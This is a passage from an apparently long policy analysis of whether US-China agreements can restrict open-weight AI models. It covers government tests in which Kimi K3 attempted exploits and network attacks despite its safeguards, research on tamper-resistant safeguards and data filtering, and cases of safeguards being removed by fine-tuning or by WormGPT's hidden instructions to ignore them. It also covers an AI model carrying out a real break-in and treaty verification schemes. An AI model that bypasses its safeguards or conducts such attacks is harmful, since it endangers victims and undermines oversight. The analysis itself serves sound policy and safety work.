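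Only the person running a downloaded copy can watch what it does, but many people rent access to the large open models instead. According to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such access, were Chinese open-weight models. The companies that host these models could monitor the traffic, but anyone planning an attack has a reason to choose a host that doesn't, or to buy a server and run the model themselves.

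Developers can't make people who have downloaded a model accept a correction. Moonshot AI could train Kimi K3 to refuse more hacking requests and publish the improved version, but people who have the files from July can keep using them, and those who prefer the old behaviour will. Nor can a developer suspend or recall the downloaded copies, because it can shut down only its own service.

Responsibility for an open-weight model's behaviour is divided among several parties. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, an anonymous account fine-tunes it to stop refusing harmful requests, a firm in a third country rents out the result, and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's network. The customer has committed a crime, but the others can each argue, with some justification, that someone else caused the behaviour. The Paris Declaration says that everyone is responsible according to their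 role and that laws need to make clear who is accountable when harm crosses borders, but it does not say how to divide the blame in a case like this.

Even if nobody modifies a model's weights, its behaviour also depends on the software around it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model act on its own, for example by opening files or running code. A developer could test a model honestly, find that it crosses no red line, and publish it, and a user could then give it tools that let it cross one.

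### What government testers found in Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, so no outsider had weakened its safeguards. The safeguards still did not stop it from trying to exploit the Chrome flaws or attack the simulated company network. The Chrome test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures progress in stages, so K3 could score 32 percent without ever running code of the attacker's choosing. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

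K3 succeeded on the network in one of ten attempts, which by a standard calculation is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The testers called their results preliminary, and they ran only some of their evaluations because of the way K3 was hosted. But the finding on safeguards depends only on K3 having tried, not on how often it succeeded.

For ordinary attackers, the gap between K3 and the best American models may be smaller than it was in the tests. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. Customers of these closed services will therefore often get less help than the testers did, while K3's users can get everything it is capable of.

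The testers concluded that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it and gives it initial access. That is close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks, since one intrusion can easily cause a small company serious losses. It is arguable, though, whether a system is acting "autonomously" if a human has to choose the target. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same simulation, and the most reliable did so in seven of ten attempts. If the two governments banned this ability, those models' developers would already be breaking the rule, while a higher threshold would have allowed Moonshot to publish K3.

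CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and found that this model's safeguards, too, allowed help with developing exploits. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting prompts designed to trick it. But CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, even if the model resists such prompts well. Removing safeguards costs little compared with training a model, and people share the modified versions, so most users who want one need no technical skill.

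Stricter refusals would also make attacks harder to investigate. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, Hall reported. A rule that made every model refuse work on attacks would have hindered the victim's own investigation.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

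If a safeguard stayed in place when users fine-tuned the model, a red line could hold without an operator. Researchers have been trying to build such safeguards for several years. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated the attacker during training. They repeatedly fine-tuned the model towards harm, then adjusted the original weights so that this fine-tuning would achieve less. They reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), whereas ordinary refusals disappeared after a few.

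Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024) then tested defences of this type in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes in how they ran the attack defeated protections that had looked durable. This matters for any treaty that relies on tests of safeguards, because a developer can sincerely report a safeguard as strong after trying only the attacks it was designed against.

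Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters to remove text relevant to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

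The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so an attack of that size needs about

6 × 6.9 × 10^9 weights × 3 × 10^8 tokens = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

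One data-centre chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in less than nine hours. A model that uses 104 billion weights per token, as Kimi K3 does, would need about fifteen times as much computation, which would take one such chip five or six days, although K3 would not fit on a single chip. The computing alone would not deter a well-funded group. Finding the text might, because 300 million tokens is roughly 2,000 books, and choosing the right ones requires a good deal of knowledge of biology.

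Filtering did not stop the simpler method of putting the missing information into the prompt, where the filtered models could use it. A model with a search engine can likewise use whatever it finds. Filtering removes the model's own store of knowledge, which matters most to a user who doesn't know what to look for. The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering works at the frontier. A model with hundreds of times as many weights might infer some of the missing information from related, ordinary science.

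Data filters miss some dangerous text and discard some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) addresses this weakness with a method that steers knowledge of a subject into a chosen set of weights during training and then deletes those weights. When researchers used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, an attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as with an older method of making models forget. This is a real gain, but the test covered general biology in a model far smaller than any that governments worry about.

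None of this helps much with hacking, the danger that the government testers measured in K3. Knowledge about particular pathogens is a small part of what a model learns, and most users don't notice when it is missing. Skill at finding flaws in software is much harder to separate from skill at writing and repairing it, which many customers pay for. If a developer filtered out everything useful to an attacker, the model would be poor at programming.

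An agreement could still use these methods. A developer can promise to filter the training data and to show, before publication, that the finished model withstood a stated amount of hostile fine-tuning, though it cannot honestly promise that the model will never help with a biological weapon, however people modify it. Webster thinks that Beijing, if it became more worried about biological or chemical misuse, might require such measures instead of prohibiting open releases. He notes that China's emerging rules on generative AI already cover stages from the choice of training data onwards. The two governments would have to agree on what to filter, though, and both may be reluctant to share their lists of the most dangerous knowledge.

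### Licence terms

Developers can also release the weights under a licence that forbids military use or work on weapons, and that requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same conditions. The red line would then apply, at least formally, to everyone who handles a copy.

Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, that researchers, some at a People's Liberation Army institute, had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence work. Meta called any such use unauthorised, but Reuters noted that the company had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public. That same month Meta waived the ban for American defence agencies.

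To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible, find a court with power over them and be willing to pay for the case. Someone planning an attack already risks prison, so a claim for damages won't deter them. The developer may not want to sue, since developers often publish models to get them widely used.

Licence conditions work better against large companies. The main conditions in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 are aimed at big commercial hosts, which are easy to find and have assets and reputations to lose. Moonshot wrote those conditions to protect its revenue, but governments could require developers to add others, such as a duty on hosts to screen for attacks and close the accounts responsible. That would restore some of the monitoring that closed services have, but only for users who rent access from a host, not for people who run their own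 copies. A state could also impose the same duty on hosts directly by law, without relying on the licence.

### Whom a red line can still bind

A red line can be a duty on the developer before publication, when the developer can still decide whether to release the model. The duty has to cover versions an attacker could make by altering the model, as well as the version the developer trained. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested for this by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model still did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields.

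The Beijing line on weapons could be rewritten to follow this pattern. Testers would fine-tune the model for a fixed period and give it search tools and relevant documents. If they then obtained substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to keep the weights private. Checking compliance would mean checking what one company did on one date. But the test result would be out of date fairly soon, because attackers keep finding better methods after the release.

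After a model is published, a rule can bind only the people who use it. Such a rule applies however the model is modified, because it doesn't depend on the model's properties. Many such rules already exist. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members, including the United States and China, to prohibit anyone under their jurisdiction from making such weapons, with or without AI, and breaking into computers is a crime in both countries. The November understanding on military decisions also binds users, namely the two armed forces. An agreement could add police cooperation or heavier penalties for using AI in such crimes, but these measures would mostly take effect after the harm, and only against people the police can find.

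Self-replication is a hard case for both duties because it could happen even if the developer followed the rule and the user never meant to break one. A developer might test a model properly and find that it cannot copy itself. A year later, a hobbyist might give the model better tools, ask it for something harmless and lose control of it. Courts could treat the hobbyist as negligent, but only if someone can trace the copies back to the first machine.

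## What can two governments do about developers and users outside their control?

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could at most bind American and Chinese developers. Companies in other countries also publish strong models, several governments have based national projects on Chinese ones, and criminals can use anything they can download. A few groups train models on machines spread over several continents. How much the two governments can do about any of these developers and users depends mostly on how much computing power that developer or user needs from others.

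### Developers in third countries

The French company Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. The model has one trillion weights and uses 52 billion of them at a time, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months, on some 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, as Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, the training took about

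4,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds = 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The assumed speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but a training limit of 10^27 FLOP would still not have affected Mistral, even if France had signed it.

By Mistral's own figures, its model is about as good as the best Chinese open models and well behind the best closed ones. Mistral reports 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, against 40 for GLM-5.3. The model scores 51 on an index of skill at finding and repairing software flaws, against 57 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In blind comparisons, graders chose its code over Kimi K3's in 64 percent of cases, but over that of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, in only 22 percent. If the United States and China had banned new open releases in September, the public would still have received a model about as good as GLM-5.3 in October.

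The US government has some influence over Mistral because the company depends on American chips, and Washington could attach conditions to future deliveries. But Mistral already owns the chips it used for Large 4. It is also using a €3 billion funding round to expand its European data centres, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. The French government has its own reasons to protect Mistral, since its armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the company in January.

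Mistral's customers also want more dependable access than closed American models give them. Co-founder Guillaume Lample said that some had little or no access to closed models for defending their systems, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. His colleague Pierre Stock added that it is much harder to cut people off from a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet. Bessent called American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), but a French hospital can use those laboratories' closed models only as long as the company and the American government allow it.

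France might accept a rule on testing more readily than a ban. For three weeks before the release, Mistral offered a monitored preview to the public and a separate service that let cybersecurity companies and state authorities examine the model's hacking ability in more depth. A release rule could use the same interval if somebody had the power to stop the upload. Testers would need to check more than refusal rates. Mistral's model refused 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests in the company's own measurements, but Kimi K3 refused 94 percent and still attempted attacks in the British and American government tests.

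A bilateral ban would also give third-country developers a commercial reason to stay outside it. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and the American companies stopped publishing model weights, Mistral would have the best open-weight model, and developers such as the makers of South Korea's Solar Open 2 would have a better chance of catching up with the leaders. Their governments would give up that advantage by joining the ban.

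### Countries that build on published models

Many more countries use open weights than could produce a leading model. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with part of the funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese company Abeja used Alibaba's Qwen for another Geniac model, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen.

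An agreement could not take away the models these projects have already downloaded, but the projects would lose access to the successors. A country whose national model is built on DeepSeek V3, which is almost two years old, can keep fine-tuning it. To keep up, though, it needs a newer model, which it must download, train at great expense or rent from a foreign company.

China is using access to AI models as a tool of diplomacy. On 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general present, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its declared aim is to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, except that the bank offers loans and the new organisation mainly offers access to models. Members already had much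 of that access before they signed, because the models' weights were public.

The main evidence of what the members expect is what Beijing has promised them. Since anyone can download the current models, the main benefits of membership are access to later models and help in using them. A release limit would cap the capability of the models members could download, while American and Chinese companies kept improving the models on their own servers. To a government that joined to close the gap, Beijing would seem to be withdrawing its offer jointly with its richest rival, the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divided states in a similar way, but few of the states it left without nuclear weapons had previously had access to them.

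Beijing would also give up some influence by restricting open models, because countries that stop receiving the technology would have less reason to accept China's rules. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Cheung and Wang report that he calls this "using technology to carry rules".

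The members' objection would be weaker if the limit covered only models that could do exceptional harm. A clinic that wants translation or a ministry that wants help with paperwork could use a less capable model. Hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill, however, so a limit on hacking skill would also block models that software companies in these countries want. China could instead give the restricted weights to member governments under conditions. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. But 29 governments would then hold the weights, and a leak from any one of them would make the weights public.

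### What criminals and terrorists gain

Criminals who run their own copy of a model avoid the monitoring of a closed service, but their model is usually about half a year behind the best closed ones. That tradeoff suits someone who values privacy and permanent access more than the highest ability.

The clearest evidence that people misuse freely available models comes from child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts reported that offenders were fine-tuning freely available video models on existing abuse footage. A closed service with working filters would have refused the requests and could have reported the customers.

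The documented hacking cases from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on a malicious program called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. The program sent descriptions of tasks to a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face, then ran the commands the model returned. APT28 works for a state, but criminals could copy the method. Hugging Face could also have cut off the program's access to the hosted model.

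In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two versions of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other ran on xAI's closed model Grok, with hidden instructions to ignore its safeguards. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with modest skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Outside researchers who studied the attacker's exposed server reported that it contained work done with both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

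There is less evidence about terrorism. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT, a closed service, about explosives. There is no well-documented attack in which an open-weight model played a decisive part. That is somewhat reassuring, but the models able to give the most help are also the newest, so they have the shortest track record.

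### Do AI-based attacks come from Chinese models?

According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that foreign models, most of them Chinese, had spread around the world. In its account, he said any AI-based attack seen today comes from those Chinese models, but the article quotes no evidence from him. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne has him saying only that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models.

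AI attacks have also involved models run by American companies. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November that year it said that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, among the best-known AI attacks of the year, was carried out by an OpenAI model that OpenAI itself was running.

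A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Anthropic can describe attacks made with Claude because it sees its customers' traffic, but nobody sees the traffic of a model on an attacker's own server. Published cases therefore probably undercount attacks that used open models, and Bessent may have intelligence that he cannot publish. Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, if any. French prosecutors blamed an Iranian cyber unit for an October attack that switched supermarket freezers to defrost and spoiled food at around 700 retailers. They cited the use of Farsi and internet addresses in Iran (Ronald and Bairin, 2026, *France blames Iran for ‘unprecedented’ supermarket fridge cyberattack*). Such evidence can help identify the attackers and their machines, but it does not show whether they used an AI model.

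In the attacks on record, attackers have used whatever models were convenient, not only Chinese ones. An agreement by Beijing to stop further releases would do less for American security than if Chinese models were behind every attack, because attackers who lost access to new Chinese models could turn to Mistral's or to American ones. The two governments can also pursue the attackers, but they have no extradition treaty with each other, and neither can arrest people in Russia or Iran.

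### Training across scattered machines

Developers without a data centre could in principle pool their machines. In an ordinary training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the same model and process different text. After each step, they combine their calculated changes to the weights. For a model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each, every group has to send about 20 gigabytes per step. That can take less than a second inside a data centre but takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and training needs many thousands of steps.

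In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training a model across separate sites with little communication between them. Each site trains its own copy for, for example, 500 steps without contacting the others, then sends only the total change. The sites average these changes and start the next round from the result. In their tests on small models, the method worked about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Other researchers have since reduced communication further by compressing the messages.

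In 2024 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on one trillion tokens of text. The run used up to 112 chips on three continents. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, followed in March 2026. Anyone with a suitable server could join that run, which seems to be the largest of its kind so far. Both runs were still small, at about 6 × 10²² and 4.8 × 10²³ operations respectively, assuming six operations per weight per token.

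| Model | Training computation, in FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (scattered) | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B (scattered) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 4 (rough estimate above) | 2 × 10^25 | 40 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |

The largest scattered training run grew eightfold in about sixteen months, although two runs are too few to establish a trend. Adding participants does not solve every problem, because the basic method requires each site to have enough memory for the whole model, and averaging the work of many sites that rarely communicate makes training less efficient. These projects have also had known organisers, some of them in the United States, whom a government could order to stop.

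Scattered machines are better suited to improving an existing model than to training a new one. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 in 2025 from an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers' machines made many attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and a central group of chips used the scored attempts to adjust the weights. Each attempt required almost no communication with other machines. Decentralised developers can therefore start at the capability floor at no cost. A release limit on the big companies would also restrain these developers by keeping that floor from rising.

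### A coalition without universal membership

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argues that an agreement can work even if many countries refuse to join. Its members want to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until it is safe. Their argument starts from how few companies supply AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants, with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips need.

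A coalition of the United States, China and the other countries in the chip supply chain could refuse to supply outsiders with chips or chipmaking machines. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Members would gather their own chips in monitored clusters so that nobody outside could rent them for forbidden training. They would also prohibit their citizens and companies from assisting such training abroad, and offer AI researchers safer jobs so that fewer would move to countries outside the coalition. If a project went ahead anyway, the coalition would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy the project's hardware.

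Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would also get technical help. Members would close their markets to AI services from countries that stayed out. The team admits that outsiders could keep improving algorithms until they needed far fewer chips, but thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years. It also concedes that a pause cannot remove the danger entirely unless it is global.

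This argument is fairly convincing for the training of new frontier models, which takes thousands of advanced chips running for months in buildings that are hard to hide. Even Mistral's much smaller run used about 4,000 chips. Most of these controls do not affect published weights, because someone has already done the training. The team's only comment on this is that outsiders without many chips could not run existing high-end models "in a cost-competitive manner".

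That would hurt a company in a non-member country that sells AI services, since its customers would go to cheaper competitors, but it would do little to stop an attacker. Mistral's compressed version of Large 4 runs on four advanced chips, a thousandth of the number used to train it, so a coalition that found every cluster of a hundred chips would still miss servers this small. One full attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If controls made computing ten times as expensive, the attempt would cost $460, which is still small compared with the ransom from one successful break-in. The team's agreement targets superintelligence rather than crime, so this limits what others can conclude from the argument more than it reveals an error in it.

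Cloud services give the coalition more control over large-scale harm, because hosts in member countries could screen for customers who want to run thousands of copies of a model at once. But as developers fit the same ability into smaller models, the coalition would eventually have to control gaming cards and desktop computers. Hundreds of millions of people own this hardware, and no government has proposed controlling it.

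A bigger difficulty at present is that the team's plan needs the United States and China to control chips together, while Washington uses chip controls against Beijing. Bessent said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted November's curb on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). He argued that a ban on selling chips to Chinese companies made no sense if they could rent the same chips elsewhere. The team gives nearly the same reason for monitoring remote access, but the existing curb is aimed at China, which would have to help run the controls under the team's plan.

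Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips that Washington still lets them buy, because China is building its own supply. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Once China can make enough chips, it could also sell them to countries that the coalition had cut off. China's membership in the coalition would then matter even more, and Washington would have less to offer in exchange for it.

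An agreement to limit the publication of model weights needs different members from an agreement to limit chips. It needs every country with a developer able to release a model more capable than the best open-weight model available, since a single upload can make it available worldwide. In late 2026 that list is short, with France the clearest addition to the US and China. But the list could grow if training efficiency triples each year, because a run that took Mistral 4,000 chips in 2026 would take about 1,300 in 2027 and fewer than 450 in 2028.

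## Is a promise not to release weights easier to verify than a limit on training?

A promise not to release weights is much easier to verify than a training limit if the developer breaks the promise openly, because everyone can see the upload. It is harder to verify if someone releases the weights anonymously or shares them privately. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run can stop it, but nobody can withdraw weights that have already been published.

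### Finding the chips

The most detailed plan for a training limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same MIRI team that proposed the chip coalition. Its draft treaty of fifteen articles would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. These limits are very low compared with the compute used for recent models. DeepSeek V4-Pro used almost ten times the maximum compute, and Mistral Large 4 used roughly twenty times. Even Covenant-72B, which was trained on scattered machines, would have needed approval.

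Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Owners would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that much computing power, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Each country would have 120 days to bring these clusters into declared facilities. The other side would compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and data on electricity use.

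The lower the limit, the smaller the clusters that inspectors need to find. The draft's figures imply that one H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so the number of seconds needed to break a limit is the limit divided by the product of 10^15 and the number of chips. The last column of the table shows how hard the drafters think each cluster would be to find.

| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
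|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years | Challenging |

A training limit of 10^27 FLOP would be fairly easy to police, since breaking it within a year takes more than 30,000 chips. But restraining today's open developers would require a limit of around 10^25 FLOP, which a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach in four months. Inspectors might not be able to enforce that lower limit.

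Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident about finding secret data centres. They think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that smaller ones are too easy to hide. They would rather track each chip from the factory, because fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips. Tracking works better for new chips than for existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and Nvidia's sales records would not show where those are. China's own chips would need a separate count.

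### Inspecting the sites

Once a site is on the register, much of the inspectors' work is simple. They count the chips, install cameras and check that nobody removes anything. Under the draft, a run above 10^22 FLOP would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, who could examine the training code and data.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. But each inspection would need consensus from an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries could still use their intelligence agencies to investigate. Even so, the draft is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives members no right to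 refuse a short-notice inspection.

### Checking what the chips compute

A data centre that answers customers' questions can use the same chips as one that trains a forbidden model, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. One method is to account for the chips' time. The operator declares every job, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors accept those hours as explained, then check whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

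Take a site with 10,000 H100s and a limit of 10^25 FLOP. One chip does about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a forbidden run needs

10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) = 2.8 million chip-hours.

A forbidden run would take only about 3 percent of the site's 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. Inspectors would have to account for the other 97 percent without letting either side steal the other's code. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

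Another method limits the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip running a trained model for users sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not easily train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options for the near future because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code.

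The main weakness of limiting connection speeds is the kind of distributed training that DiLoCo made possible. If developers can train with 500 times less communication, connections have to be roughly 500 times slower to stop them, which would also interfere with permitted services that produce images or video. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into distributed training as well.

Engineers could also seal each chip in a box with a second processor that monitors its work. The box would destroy the chip if someone opened it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which technicians could fit it to existing chips. Each government would have to be sure the other had not built a secret way around it.

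### Asking people

A large secret project needs engineers, suppliers and managers, any of whom might reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find such projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, although lie detectors would add little reliable evidence.

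Insiders will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing. Scher thinks a secret project may eventually need only computers. Efficiency gains would also gradually undermine a fixed limit on training, so the MIRI draft bans research into more efficient training too. This research is harder to police than training itself. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

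### Which of these tools exist

Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could have a chip register, satellite searches, interviews and whistleblower programmes ready in under a year. They estimate that chips that report their own location are two to four years away, and say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Scher found in 2026 that monitoring what chips compute still needs significant research. If Washington and Beijing signed a training limit now, they could count chips and question people, but they would need inspectors inside the data centres to learn what the chips were doing.

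Most of this work concerns whether a tool can work, not whether a government would accept it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements through hardware, leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, as well as consumer graphics cards. The sovereignty problem may be the hardest. China would have to admit American inspectors to the data centres that its companies and perhaps its armed forces depend on, and the United States would have to do the same for Chinese inspectors.

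### What the MIRI draft does about weights

None of the draft's fifteen articles bans publishing a model. An appendix on preparatory steps suggests that the United States and China develop standards for open-weight models that could help with biological and similar weapons. Leaving out a ban makes some sense, because under the draft nobody could train a new general-purpose model above 10^24 FLOP. An agreement with a higher limit would need a rule on release more.

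Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. They instead propose a ban on further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. This would prevent a company from turning an old open model into a much stronger one, but not harmful fine-tuning. Restoring filtered knowledge about biological threats to a model of Kimi K3's size would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, if the compute needed rises in proportion to the number of weights used per token. That is one five-hundredth of the ban's threshold and one fiftieth of the level at which monitoring would begin.

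### Noticing a release

A developer that publishes weights usually wants people to use them, so it announces the release. A government needs only a few people to monitor Hugging Face, its Chinese counterpart ModelScope and the main file-sharing networks, and they don't need permission to enter any building. Rival companies and hobbyists would probably notice a major release within hours anyway.

Showing that the release broke the promise takes longer. If the two governments had banned publishing models above a certain level of hacking ability, someone would have to test the new model. The British and American testers did not publish even preliminary results on Kimi K3 until a week after its launch. If a release were unannounced, people would be copying the files while the testers worked.

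### When nobody admits to the release

Anyone can see a published file, but they may not be able to tell who published it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the online forum 4chan. A treaty would have to settle whether a leak like this one breaks the United States' promise not to release weights.

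In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of one of Mistral's closed models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old model, and said that the copy contained a watermark. The public learned where the model came from because Mistral chose to confirm it. A company whose government faced sanctions for the leak would have a strong reason to stay silent.

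The possibility of theft also makes a promise not to release weights harder to verify. Scher writes that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. A company that had secretly released its own model could therefore blame hackers, and its government could not easily disprove this even if it wanted to. An honest company would give the same explanation after a real theft.

Sometimes the publisher is known but it is unclear which government is responsible, as when a Chinese company publishes through a subsidiary in Singapore. An agreement can address this by making each government responsible for companies controlled from its territory. Distillation by a developer in a third country is harder to cover, because the company that sold it the model's answers would not have released any weights.

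The two governments could avoid arguments about intent by each accepting responsibility for every release of its companies' restricted models, including leaks and thefts. That would encourage better security. It would also give a hostile state a reason to steal a model and publish it, since the agreement would penalize the victim.

### Tests of a model's ancestry

Ancestry tests can show whether a published model comes from a particular closed one. The most direct kind compares the two models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. A strong match is therefore good evidence that one model came from the other, or that both came from the same ancestor.

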